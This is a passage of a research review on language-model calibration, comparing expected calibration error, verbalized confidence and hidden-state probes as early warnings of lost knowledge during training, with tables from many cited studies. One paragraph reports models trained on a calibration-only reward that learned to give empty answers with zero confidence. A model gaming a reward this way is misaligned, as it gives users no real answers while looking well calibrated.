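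|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu (Llama 3.1 8B) | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3% → 64.1% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43.4% → 44.8% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1% → 66.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3% → 65.1% |

Temperature scaling removed between 42% and 60% of the ECE, so at least that share of the miscalibration came from the scale of the logits. These four models are not a representative sample of post-trained models. Xiao and colleagues chose them partly because their calibration was notably poor, and left out Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B, which was reasonably well calibrated in their tests.

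Jin and colleagues object that a temperature fitted on one kind of question transfers badly to others, so a model would need a different temperature for every use. Xiao and colleagues' results on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions they kept out of the fitting, only partly support this. The fitted temperature cut Vicuna's ECE from 0.085 to 0.022, but OLMo 2's only from 0.133 to 0.116. When they repeated the calculation with 14 bins instead of 10, OLMo 2's ECE fell from 0.091 to 0.027, so whether its temperature transferred depended on the number of bins. Changing the bins also moved OLMo 2's ECE before temperature scaling by 0.04, as much as many plausible alarm thresholds. A team that monitors ECE has to fix the bins in advance, and should probably check that an alarm survives a different choice.

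Xiao and colleagues also offer an account of when calibration can be restored at no cost. Among all the models within reach of current architectures and training, take the most accurate one whose ECE is zero, and call its accuracy $a^*$. A model with accuracy below $a^*$ is "calibratable", meaning that it could reach an ECE of zero without losing accuracy. A model above $a^*$ is not, and has to trade one for the other. They prove that for any accuracy $a$ there is some model with

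$$\mathrm{ECE}\le 2\,|a^*-a|$$

where the ECE is a variant that averages over all four letters, not only the chosen one. If $a^*$ were 60%, for instance, some model with 55% accuracy would have an ECE of at most 0.10. The theorem says that such a model exists. It doesn't say that training will find it.

Nobody knows how to compute $a^*$ for a real model, and Xiao and colleagues leave this open. The supposed impossibility above $a^*$ is also doubtful, at least for ordinary ECE, because any model above $a^*$ can bring its ECE to zero by giving every answer a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. The trade-off looks more like a result of their fine-tuning than a limit on what models can do. When they trained on the text of the questions as well as the answers, accuracy rose to between 60% and 85%, but ECE was higher than with the gentler repair in all four models, despite an added penalty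 on miscalibration.

### Which stage does the harm

Zhu and colleagues found that supervised tuning harmed calibration much more than RLHF did, while Xiao and colleagues report the opposite. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) compared training methods more directly. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on the same data separately with SFT, DPO, and GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores several answers to a question against one another. On classification and multiple-choice tasks, they measured token confidence in the chosen label. On tasks with free-form answers, they used a variant of P(True) in which the model judges its own answer with "Yes" or "No".

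The reported averages cover seven tests. The table shows one of them, TriviaQA without supporting documents, separately because it requires the model to recall facts from its weights.

| Training | Average accuracy | Average ECE | Average AUROC | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | TriviaQA AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 | 54.2% | 0.255 | 0.829 |
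| SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 | 52.5% | 0.050 | 0.908 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 | 54.4% | 0.191 | 0.869 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 | 53.3% | 0.172 | 0.851 |

In Xie and colleagues' results, neither reinforcement learning nor DPO raised the average ECE, although they argue from theory that both make models overconfident and describe the results as confirming it. The only average that got worse was DPO's discrimination, which fell from 0.806 to 0.785. They attribute the lower ECE to the gain in accuracy. On average, this accounts for most of GRPO's effect, since accuracy rose by 0.024 and the ECE fell by 0.028, and for about two thirds of DPO's. It doesn't explain the results on TriviaQA, where GRPO hardly changed accuracy and DPO slightly lowered it, yet the ECE fell by 0.064 and 0.083 respectively, so the confidences themselves must have improved.

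The SFT row matters more for early warning. On TriviaQA, accuracy fell by 1.7 points, while ECE dropped to a fifth of its earlier value and discrimination improved considerably. The fall in accuracy is small enough that it could be chance, but if the model did lose facts, both confidence measures improved as it lost them.

Differences in training data probably explain most of the conflict over SFT. Zhu and colleagues trained on general instructions and tested on other material, and calibration got worse. Vicuna belongs with this result, although Xiao and colleagues label it an RLHF model. Its developers say they fine-tuned Llama 2 on about 125,000 user-shared conversations, which is SFT, so its ECE of 0.142 is not evidence against preference training. Calibration improved with Xie and colleagues' SFT and Xiao and colleagues' repair, which both used questions of the tested kind with correct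 answers. This pattern fits the theory of cross-entropy, under which calibration is guaranteed only on material like the training data. Xie and colleagues also trained on the Yes/No questions about the model's own answers, so they taught the model the same confidence that they later measured. Xiao and colleagues' repair also helped on ARC-Challenge, but those questions have the same lettered format.

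The starting model explains part of the remaining difference between studies. Qwen3-4B-Instruct had already been through reinforcement learning and began with an ECE of 0.163, and Zhu and colleagues' RLHF run began from an instruction-tuned model. In both studies that found reinforcement learning harmless, earlier training may already have damaged calibration. A better test would start from a well-calibrated SFT checkpoint, apply full preference training, and use the same confidence measure on the same questions before and after.

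The reinforcement learning algorithm may also harm calibration in ways that preference data alone would not. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) kept RLHF's reward model but replaced reinforcement learning with supervised training on the model's own highest-scoring answers, plus a penalty for moving away from the original model. On models built from LLaMA-7B, they report better calibration than with ordinary RLHF. However, 37% of the RLHF runs in their parameter searches diverged and only 15% increased the reward, so reinforcement learning that works properly might compare better.

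Task format also affects calibration. Instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own output than when the user supplies it, and Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense attribute part of the calibration damage from post-training to this conversational setting. Comparing a base model that completes plain text with an assistant that replies in a chat therefore changes both the training and the format.

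A model can look well or badly calibrated depending on how its confidence is measured. In Xie and colleagues' tests, the nine-billion-parameter GLM-4 had an ECE between 0.016 and 0.086 on the four tasks that used label probabilities, and between 0.137 and 0.315 on the three that used its Yes/No verdict on its own answers. The tasks also differed, so the confidence measure may not explain the whole gap. *Beyond Binary Rewards* compares two confidence measures on the same answers from a Qwen2.5-7B model after reinforcement learning. The average probability of the answer's tokens and the verbalized confidence had nearly the same ECE, 0.36 and 0.37, but the token probabilities had an AUROC of 0.72, while the verbalized confidence had 0.50, no better than guessing. Tian and colleagues' finding that verbalized confidence is better than token probabilities evidently doesn't hold for every model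 trained by reinforcement learning.

### When the ECE falls for the wrong reason

The same study reports a large fall in ECE. The researchers trained OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several paragraphs in the prompt, using reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers. They measured verbalized confidence before and after training, on HotpotQA and on a group of other tests, and did the same with the base version of Qwen2.5-7B.

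| Model and test | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, HotpotQA | 16.4% → 61.7% | 0.79 → 0.38 | 0.78 → 0.38 | 0.55 → 0.51 |
| OLMo 2, other tests | 47.8% → 50.8% | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.48 → 0.48 | 0.56 → 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5, HotpotQA | 39.7% → 63.0% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5, other tests | 53.3% → 53.9% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.41 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |

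OLMo 2's ECE on HotpotQA halved because its accuracy rose by 45 points, not because it became better at judging its own answers. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals accuracy plus ECE, which gives about 0.95 before training and 1.00 after. Had confidence stayed at 0.95, the ECE would have fallen further, to about 0.34. The model could not tell its right answers from its wrong ones before or after training, as its AUROC started close to 0.5 and moved closer.

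Even the gain in accuracy may have little to do with knowledge. HotpotQA supplies the relevant paragraphs, and the scoring accepted only exact matches with the reference answer, so a model can gain many points by learning to phrase its answers like the reference answers. On the other tests, OLMo 2 gained only three points.

Qwen2.5's ECE fell on one group of tests and rose by 0.06 on the other, where accuracy increased slightly. A team using that rise as a warning of lost knowledge would have had a false alarm. The comparison is less reliable because the researchers also changed how they asked for confidence. The base model wrote its confidence in a marked field, while the trained model completed a sentence about its confidence that the researchers had added after its answer.

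When a model states a confidence near 100% for every answer, its ECE is just its error rate. After training, OLMo 2 was wrong on 38.3% of HotpotQA questions and had an ECE of 0.38, while Qwen2.5 was wrong on 37.0% and had an ECE of 0.37. On the other tests, Qwen2.5 was wrong on 46.1% and had an ECE of 0.46. If such a model began to forget, its ECE would rise as its accuracy fell, by the same amount, so it would give no early warning. The trained Qwen2.5 looked well calibrated on CommonsenseQA because it stated near-100% confidence there too and about 90% of its answers were right.

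Token-based confidence can cluster in a similar way. Xie and colleagues let Qwen3-4B-Instruct look up documents for TriviaQA questions whenever its confidence was below a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions with a lookup only from 25% to 31%, because few answers had a confidence between those values. After SFT, the same change increased the share from 2% to 84%. A gradual loss of confidence would be much easier to see in the model after SFT.

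The ECE can also fall while accuracy falls. In another experiment in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, the researchers gave Qwen2.5-7B a short round of SFT, then trained it on mathematics with a reward for both correct answers and calibrated confidence. On tests outside mathematics, accuracy fell from 47.8% to 43.8%, while the ECE improved from 0.45 to 0.18. The researchers read the outputs and found that the model often reached the right answer in its reasoning but put an unrelated number in the answer field. Adding a line to the prompt telling it not to do this raised accuracy to 49.8%. Most of the missing knowledge had therefore been suppressed rather than erased, and neither problem could be detected from the ECE.

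In the extreme case, optimising for calibration alone, a model can lose all its measured ability and still have a nearly perfect ECE. When the researchers rewarded their 63%-accurate Qwen2.5 model only for calibrated confidence, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of zero, so its accuracy and ECE were both zero. Xiao and colleagues saw much the same when they trained Tulu on their calibration penalty by itself. Accuracy fell from 62% to 25%, the level of guessing, with an ECE of 0.0002. Ordinary forgetting doesn't involve this incentive, so these runs don't show what a monitor would usually measure.

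### Whether the ECE moves first within a run

Measuring a lead time requires measuring both ECE and accuracy many times during a single run, until accuracy has clearly fallen, which none of these studies did.

Zhu and colleagues' instruction-tuning runs come closest to measuring calibration at every stage, with three measurements each. ECE rose from pass to pass while accuracy stayed broadly stable. An early warning would begin this way, but the runs ended without the drop in accuracy that would confirm it, so an alarm based on rising ECE would have been false in those runs. Further passes might have lowered accuracy too, but it is equally possible that the model would have grown more overconfident without forgetting anything.

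*Beyond Binary Rewards* plots the Brier-based reward throughout training on HotpotQA, rather than only before and after. That reward and the reward for correct answers both rose smoothly. Because the model was improving at the task throughout, the curve can't show whether the Brier-based reward would fall before a model starts losing knowledge.

On MMLU, the ECE of Pythia 1.4B fell for most of pretraining and then rose at step 143,000, the last checkpoint. Zhu and colleagues suggest that overfitting may have caused the rise, but note that they cannot test this because Pythia has no later checkpoints. Later checkpoints might not have helped, because the model's accuracy on MMLU was so close to chance that it had almost no room to fall.

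## Probes and stated confidence compared inside one trained model

Probes are usually better calibrated than stated confidence when researchers measure both in the same trained model. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) studied Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained by reinforcement learning to forecast news events. The model receives a question and some news articles, reasons in writing, and ends with an answer and a probability. The researchers trained own-answer probes on its forecasts, trying all 36 layers, several positions in the text and three ways of pooling hidden states across tokens. They chose a probe at layer 21 that uses how the hidden-state values vary together along the reasoning.

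On 3,020 test forecasts, the probe had an ECE of 0.044 and the verbalized confidence had an ECE of 0.093. The two discriminated about equally well, with AUROCs of 0.756 and 0.758, so the probe was better only in calibration. Stated probabilities below 0.5 were about right, but forecasts stated at 0.93 were right only 70% of the time, and those stated at 0.75 only 44%. Replacing 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44 would remove much of this error without reading any hidden states.

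The probe remained better calibrated than stated confidence on questions from two other news sources. Its ECE was 0.064 against 0.089 on sports questions and 0.140 against 0.178 on questions from Al Jazeera, though its ECE on the Al Jazeera questions was three times that on the main test. Using hidden states does not guarantee good calibration, since another type of probe, which learns how much weight to give each token, discriminated well but was persistently overconfident.

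Sarfati and colleagues repeated the comparison on two general-purpose models without changing their weights. On GLM-4.7-Flash, the probe's ECE was 0.054, against 0.287 for stated confidence. On GLM-4.5-Air, the figures were 0.102 and 0.255. Here the probes also discriminated better, with an AUROC about 0.1 higher. But some of the reasoning given to the probes already contained the answer or a probability. Without those cases, the AUROC advantage was still 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air, but it was 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, with a confidence interval that included zero.

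Forecasting is an imperfect stand-in for stored knowledge. The forecaster was right on 86% to 94% of questions when the articles in its prompt contained the answer and on 26% to 33% when they did not. A probe could therefore do well partly by detecting whether the answer is in the prompt, which is unrelated to whether the weights store the fact.

### Teaching a model to state the probe's score

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, used factual questions, which are closer to the subject of this report. Their main model was Qwen3-14B, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. They trained a linear probe on 10,000 TriviaQA questions to predict, from the hidden state just before the answer, whether the answer would be right. They then applied the probe to new TriviaQA questions and to three other test sets that were not used in training.

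| Test set | Accuracy | ECE of verbalized confidence | ECE of the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 72.9% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| EntityQuestions | 26.7% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| NQ-open | 44.0% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 6.6% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

The probe also discriminated better than verbalized confidence on EntityQuestions, with an AUROC of 0.913 against 0.812. The verbalized confidence figures for NQ-open exclude more than a quarter of the answers because the model gave no usable confidence for them.

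Xi and colleagues then used the probe to train the model. They sampled 20 responses to each training question, scored each one with the probe, and replaced the confidence stated in the text with that score. After discarding responses whose wording clashed with the new number, they fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of the rest. The resulting model states its confidence in words and needs no probe. Its ECE was 0.024 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.178 for the original model, and averaged 0.113 on the other three sets, compared with 0.542. Fine-tuning on responses that kept their original confidence left the ECE at 0.159 and 0.522, so the improvement came from the new numbers rather than from fine-tuning itself.

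The probe was much worse at choosing among several answers to the same question. Picking the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as taking the most common answer. Within a question, the probe's AUROC was only 0.650, because it mostly distinguishes questions the model can answer from questions it can't. That may be the more useful ability for monitoring, which aims to find the questions the model can no longer answer. More seriously, when the model chose the same wrong answer to a multiple-choice question in all four orders of the options, the probe still gave it an average score of 0.67, and the verbalized confidence stayed high as well. If training replaced a correct answer with a consistent wrong one, both signals might miss the change.

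### A verdict lost at the threshold

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) shows that a model's output may also hold most of the information that these results suggest is only in its hidden states. The researchers gave Qwen3-0.6B the premises of a logical argument and a candidate conclusion, and asked it to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Of 1,200 conclusions, half were valid and half contained one edit that made them invalid. The model answered YES every time, so its accuracy was exactly 50%. But a probe on layer 18 separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, when tested only on logical structures absent from its training data.

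Villuri and colleagues next looked at the model's own score, the logit for YES minus the logit for NO. The model answers YES whenever this score is above zero. Valid conclusions tended to get higher scores, and the score alone reached an AUROC of 0.887, but it was positive for all 1,200 conclusions, so the model answered YES every time. The mean score was 4.6 standard deviations above zero. They fitted a single new threshold on 29 of the 30 logical structures and tested it on the remaining one, rotating through all 30. Moving the threshold from zero to about 2.93 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Setting it at the median score worked equally well, but only because they knew that half the conclusions were valid.

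A score of 2.93 corresponds to a token confidence of 0.95 in YES. If that score is typical, the ECE was roughly 0.45. But token confidence and the score had the same AUROC, 0.887, because every answer was YES and was right exactly when the conclusion was valid. As in Ravulapalli and Chadha's two-answer example, most of what the probe found could be read from the output scores.

Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect as changing the threshold. The average score moved from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, accuracy rose to 82%, and the ranking of the conclusions changed little. This matters when comparing checkpoints because, across 90 combinations of model, wording, answer words and option order, accuracy closely followed the size of this offset, while the quality of the ranking varied much less. A threshold fitted for one wording only partly suited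 another.

Villuri and colleagues use the probe and the score together to distinguish three reasons why a model's answers may be no better than chance:

| Case | AUROC of the YES-minus-NO score | AUROC of the probe | What could repair the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | High | High | A new threshold |
| Concealed verdict | About 0.5 | High | Only a method that reads hidden states |
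| Nothing there | Low | Low | Neither |

The logic task is mainly a case of a wrong threshold. In a second task, an ant follows moves on a grid and the model judges a claim about where it ends up. With four to six moves, the score reached 0.538 and the probe 0.581, which is an example of "nothing there". With two or three moves, the figures were 0.587 and 0.704, which suggests a weak verdict that was partly concealed. Neither task produced a clean case of concealment. "Nothing there" means only that a linear probe finds nothing, and another kind of classifier might find something.

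In one of their results that is not in the table, the answer words were arbitrary letters instead of YES and NO, and the four-billion-parameter model's score had an AUROC of 0.03 in one arrangement. This means the score ranked the conclusions almost perfectly but in reverse order. Moving the threshold could not fix this, but the output still clearly contained the verdict. A monitor should therefore treat an AUROC far below 0.5 as a sign of confused labels, not lost knowledge.

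The probe's lead over the score shrank with model size, from 0.076 in AUROC at 0.6 billion parameters to 0.010 at 4 billion and 0.008 at 8 billion. The last two differences are barely distinguishable from zero. Some of the probe's performance also came from cues unrelated to logic. A probe still reached 0.817 with the premises removed from the prompt, apparently because many edited conclusions looked implausible by themselves. This shortcut nearly disappeared when the edit only swapped the roles of two things in the sentence. On those edits, the probe reached 0.592 without the premises, compared with 0.915 with them.

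Villuri and colleagues found even less use for probes when the models wrote their own conclusions. Ten visible features of the answer, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes. For the four-billion-parameter model, with two other language models as strict judges, the features reached an AUROC of 0.947 and the probe reached 0.818. The models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot without examining hidden states, whereas wrong factual answers are seldom so obvious. On Xi and colleagues' three unseen test sets, a classifier using visible features and token probabilities averaged 0.697, while the model trained on probe scores averaged 0.783.

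### Giving both signals the same labels

A supervised probe learns from thousands of answers marked right or wrong, while an ordinary model receives no such labels for the confidence it states. Comparing the two therefore measures the value of the labels as well as the value of the hidden states. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) acknowledges this problem in its own comparison. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.04 for the untrained models' verbalized confidence and 0.73 after training, but the confidence after training came from a trained linear probe, so both the training and the method of measuring confidence had changed.

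The simplest way to make the comparison fair is to recalibrate the stated confidence on the probe's training questions. Isotonic regression fits a rising step function from stated confidence to observed accuracy. In Xi and colleagues' tests, it cut Qwen3-14B's ECE on TriviaQA from 0.178 to 0.013, slightly below the probe's 0.015. On the other three test sets, the same function left an average ECE of 0.274, compared with 0.056 for the probe. Recalibration also cannot improve how well the confidence ranks answers. The probe did discriminate better and transfer better to new questions, but its large ECE advantage on familiar questions came from being trained on correctness labels.

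Xi and colleagues also tested ConfTuner, which trains the model's stated confidence directly on right-or-wrong labels with a Brier penalty. In a single run, its average AUROC on the unseen sets was 0.815, higher than the 0.783 of the model trained on probe scores, but its ECE was slightly worse at 0.125. Using the labels to train a probe on hidden states is therefore not clearly better than using them to train the stated confidence directly.

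Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) made this comparison on three models and seven test sets in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*. They sampled 100 answers to each question and used the share that were correct as the target. Before answering, each model stated the chance that it could answer the question. They also measured a version of P(True), the probability the model assigned to "Yes" when asked whether it could answer. The probe read the hidden state at the end of the question. The table gives each estimate's mean squared difference from the target, so lower is better. The arrows show the effect of isotonic regression.

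| Model and test set | Verbalized confidence | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B, TriviaQA | 0.272 → 0.184 | 0.170 → 0.167 | 0.110 |
| Qwen3 8B, TriviaQA | 0.246 → 0.166 | 0.325 → 0.148 | 0.116 |
| gpt-oss-20b, TriviaQA | 0.120 → 0.081 | 0.244 → 0.142 | 0.103 |
| Olmo 3 7B, SimpleQA | 0.274 → 0.014 | 0.042 → 0.015 | 0.013 |
| Qwen3 8B, SimpleQA | 0.467 → 0.027 | 0.601 → 0.028 | 0.031 |
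| gpt-oss-20b, SimpleQA | 0.189 → 0.022 | 0.600 → 0.024 | 0.026 |

On TriviaQA, recalibration closed more than half of the gap between verbalized confidence and the probe for the two smaller models. On SimpleQA it closed nearly all of the gap, probably because models get so few of these questions right that giving every question a low confidence is nearly optimal. For gpt-oss-20b, recalibrated verbalized confidence beat the probe on six of the seven test sets and tied on the other, so the poor reputation of verbalized confidence evidently doesn't apply to every model.

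Sarfati and colleagues found the same pattern in mathematics. They trained Qwen3-8B with Ma and colleagues' method, which rewards calibrated confidence. On competition problems, the probe discriminated better than the best output measure (AUROC 0.929 against 0.865), but recalibrated verbalized confidence had the lower ECE (0.125 against 0.143).

### How strong the output baseline is

Verbalized confidence is often the weakest measure available from the output. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, tested Gemma 3 4B on 1,000 TriviaQA questions and found AUROCs of 0.554 for verbalized confidence, 0.701 for the spread of the model's probabilities for the first answer token, and 0.805 for a probe on the last layer. The probe's lead was 0.251 over verbalized confidence but only 0.104 over the token-probability spread. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use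 Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) likewise reports AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.75 for temperature-scaled token confidence and only 0.53 to 0.60 for verbalized confidence.

Verbalized confidence can also outperform token probability. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, Xi and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.825 for verbalized confidence and 0.636 for the average probability of the answer's tokens. A reasoning model has usually settled on an answer before writing it, so it may assign its tokens probabilities near 1 whether or not the answer is right. A team therefore has to test several output measures before it can say how much a probe adds.

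Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, measured how much a probe improved a classifier that already combined signals available without hidden states, including the question, the answer, token probabilities and agreement among repeated samples. On multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity, adding the probe raised AUROC by 0.029 for Qwen2.5-7B and 0.060 for Llama 3.1 8B. Llama often explained its choice, and when the classifier could also read the full explanation, the gain fell to 0.039. On a second task, which asked whether the model had invented a catalogue identifier, the gain was at most 0.004, because the identifier itself was almost enough to tell.

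A team monitoring a training run should compare the probe with the best output score after recalibration, using the same labelled questions. It should fit the recalibration once, on an early checkpoint, and keep it fixed. Refitting it at every checkpoint would return the ECE to nearly zero each time, removing the signal along with the bias.

### Hard questions and lost facts

Even a probe that beats every output score may be measuring how hard a question is. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this by predicting one model's correctness from another model's hidden states. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and took the hidden states from the question alone. On complete test sets, a probe on another model generally did about as well as a probe on the model itself. The models were right or wrong together on about 80% of factual questions, so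 evidence that a question was easy for one model usually applied to the others.

The researchers then looked only at questions where one model was right and the other wrong. On factual questions, a model's own hidden states now had an advantage of about 5%, which grew through the layers, but they had no advantage on mathematics. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives a similarly modest estimate. Its probe predicted correctness 2.4 percentage points better than the best baseline built from the prompt, a difference within the noise, and did 2.5 points worse on obscure questions.

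A probe that mainly tracks how hard a question is for models in general is less useful for early warning than for ordinary error detection. If a model forgets a well-known fact, the question is still easy for other models, so a frozen probe of this kind would keep predicting a right answer. Its AUROC would fall only after the model had started to answer wrongly, when accuracy would already show the loss. Only the part of the signal specific to the model could give a warning, and Ashuach and colleagues found that on facts this part is real but small.

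### One snapshot, many possible histories

Some researchers interpret the gap between a probe's confidence and the model's stated confidence as a readout failure, in which the model represents how likely it is to be right but does not use this when stating its confidence. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, trained one probe to predict accuracy and another to predict stated confidence. In Qwen2.5-7B, the two probes' weights were nearly perpendicular, with a cosine similarity below 0.04. This is weaker evidence of a readout failure than it may seem, because random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are also nearly perpendicular, and probes with nearly perpendicular weights can still give correlated scores.

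Their intervention is more convincing. They added a multiple of a "confidence direction" to the hidden states while the model was stating its confidence. This left the weights, and so the stored facts, unchanged, but on TriviaQA it moved a Llama model's average stated confidence from 48% down to 18% or up to 88%, depending on the sign of the multiple.

Comparing a probe with verbalized confidence inside one finished model cannot show which signal changed first. Suppose the probe has an AUROC of 0.90 and verbalized confidence has an AUROC of 0.60. Confidence may have been just as poor from the start, or it may have scored 0.85 until preference training. The probe may also have scored 0.95 a thousand steps earlier and already be declining. The final scores would be the same in each case. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), which traced inflated verbalized confidence to specific components of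 instruction-tuned models, proposes comparing pretrained, fine-tuned and RLHF checkpoints as a next step.

Villuri and colleagues found that Qwen3-0.6B answered YES almost every time even before post-training, so this bias did not originate in post-training, where people tend to reward agreement. The base model's score was offset 2.6 standard deviations above zero but still ranked conclusions with an AUROC of 0.91. The four-billion-parameter base model had almost no offset and was right 91% of the time. Whether post-training enlarged the offset in the small model remains unclear, because the two versions were tested with different prompt formats. When the tuned version received the base model's prompt, the AUROC of its score dropped to 0.60.

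## Both kinds of signal followed through saved checkpoints

Measuring one model at many saved checkpoints can show which of these histories took place. An ideal study would record accuracy, ECE and a probe's score on the same questions at every checkpoint of a run in which the model loses knowledge. No published study appears to have done this. Some researchers have tracked a probe alongside accuracy or loss, and others have tracked ECE alongside accuracy, but in most of their runs the model was improving. Those runs show the order in which abilities appear, but abilities may not disappear in the reverse order.

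### Recalling pairings during pretraining

Of the probe studies, Ravulapalli and Chadha's comes closest. They test whether a model can recall which item a prompt paired with each name. The prompt lists pairs such as "Anna: paint" and "Ben: drive", continues with some distracting words, and ends with "The task for Anna is:". The model is right if it gives the correct item a higher logit than any other candidate. Names and items change on every trial. With six pairs, picking an item from the prompt at random would be right 16.7% of the time. The probe reads the hidden state at the last token and predicts the item.

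The probe and the model were tested on the same trials of this task at every public checkpoint of Pythia 1.4B. The probe's accuracy rose from 26.1% at the first checkpoint to 97.2% at the last, while the model's reached only 61.0%. On the trials that the model still got wrong at the last checkpoint, the probe was right 95.3% of the time.

The two curves differed much less in when they began to rise. The estimated difference was 0.061 decades, where a decade is a tenfold increase in training steps. This is 15% more steps, for example step 1,150 instead of step 1,000. The confidence interval runs from 21% fewer steps to 63% more, so the data do not establish that either curve started first. The probe was also already above 16.7% at the first checkpoint, so its true onset came earlier and it may have had a large lead that was not recorded. Ravulapalli and Chadha therefore claim a difference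 in slope and final height, but not in onset. They tracked accuracy in this comparison, not ECE.

For each error in a separate set of 400 trials per checkpoint, the data include whether the probe was right and whether the model gave the correct item at least a one-in-six probability among the six items in the prompt.

| Training step | Model's accuracy | Errors on which the probe was right | Errors on which the correct item had at least 1/6 probability |
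|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 17.5% | 75 of 330 | 45 of 330 |
| 8,000 | 19.8% | 74 of 321 | 47 of 321 |
| 32,000 | 23.5% | 156 of 306 | 46 of 306 |
| 143,000 | 32.0% | 225 of 272 | 85 of 272 |

Between steps 8,000 and 32,000, the probe's accuracy on the model's errors rose from 23% to 51%, while the model's probabilities on those errors hardly changed. The probabilities improved only by the last checkpoint, so the probe may have improved first. However, there are only four checkpoints, Ravulapalli and Chadha chose the probe's layer separately at each one, and a one-in-six cut-off is a crude summary of the scores.

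They also changed the hidden states directly to see whether the answers would change to match. At step 8,000, pushing the hidden state towards the correct item fixed 239 of 298 errors, while a random push of the same size fixed 12. The later layers could therefore already use the right information. Pushing towards the item that the probe predicted fixed only 56. The two pushes are identical when the probe is correct, so the difference between 239 and 56 comes entirely from trials on which it predicted the wrong item. By step 143,000, pushing towards the probe's prediction fixed 174 of 271 errors.

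### Other orders of appearance

In *The Geometric Anatomy of Capability Acquisition in Transformers*, Billa (2026) followed probes through the training of small transformers (405,000 to 151 million parameters) on eight tasks, such as reversing digits, sorting and addition. Billa refitted a probe at each checkpoint to predict the next token of the correct answer, and counted a task as acquired once the model's accuracy had stayed at 50% or more for three checkpoints in a row. At the last checkpoint before acquisition, the probes did far better than the models. When the smallest model got 2% of the reversals right, the probe got 83% of the digits right.

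Part of the probe's lead comes from scoring the model on whole answers and the probe on single tokens. If the probe's errors are independent, 83% accuracy per digit means getting 39% of five-digit reversals entirely right, still well above the model's 2%. On addition, though, the smallest model got 43% of answers right, while the probe got 75% of digits right. By the same calculation, the probe would get 42% of three-digit answers right, so its apparent lead on addition may not exist. Billa also notes that probes can score highly on the number-comparison task even when the model's weights are random, because the probes learn the task from their labels.

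In Billa's data, the output probabilities also shifted before accuracy did. The log-probability of the correct answer crossed the midpoint of its range 3 to 15 times earlier than accuracy crossed 50%, typically when accuracy was still between 0 and 15%. A probe that changes before accuracy therefore may not change before the output probabilities. Billa did not compare the timing of the probe and the output probabilities, and did not measure calibration.

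Other measures of the hidden states change even earlier, but their timing is less informative. Billa computed RankMe, which estimates how many dimensions the hidden states effectively use, and found that it fell to a minimum and recovered before every hard task was acquired. But the minimum occurs within about the first 1,000 steps on all tasks, so it would precede anything learned later in training, and the smaller models learned the hard tasks thousands of steps later.

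The same study contains a rare case of an ability shrinking during ordinary pretraining. On a set of logical deduction puzzles, Pythia 410M reached 28% accuracy at step 100,000 and then dropped to 4%. Its RankMe on these puzzles declined gradually after step 1,000, but so did that of Pythia 2.8B, whose accuracy rose to 50%. A monitor based on that decline could not have distinguished between the two models.

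In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues found the opposite order for a different kind of probe. They trained very small transformers on texts that each contained two invented facts, either both true or both replaced by random ones. A model that can tell whether the first fact is true can predict the second more confidently. The models memorized the facts within a few steps, but a probe could separate true statements from false ones only after much longer training.

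The mechanism explains this delay. In Ravfogel and colleagues' models, the hidden state signals falsehood when the text contradicts a fact the model has stored, so a probe that reads this signal cannot work until the model has learned the fact. If later training erased the fact, the probe and the model's recall would probably fail at about the same time, unless the model first stopped comparing the text with what it had stored. Ravfogel and colleagues did not test this.

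This result differs from Billa's largely because Billa's probes had to produce the answer, while these had to evaluate a statement that already contained one.

### Probes across the stages of post-training

Post-training often damages calibration, as earlier comparisons showed, but probes for facts have largely stayed accurate through it. Wu and Wei (2026) tested such probes on Olmo 3 in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*. They built pairs of short statements from a public database of facts, changing only the answer. For example, they paired the true statement "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" with a false one ending in "United States Marine Corps". At each checkpoint they trained a new probe on up to a million labelled statements and reported its error, defined as 1 minus AUROC, on other statements.

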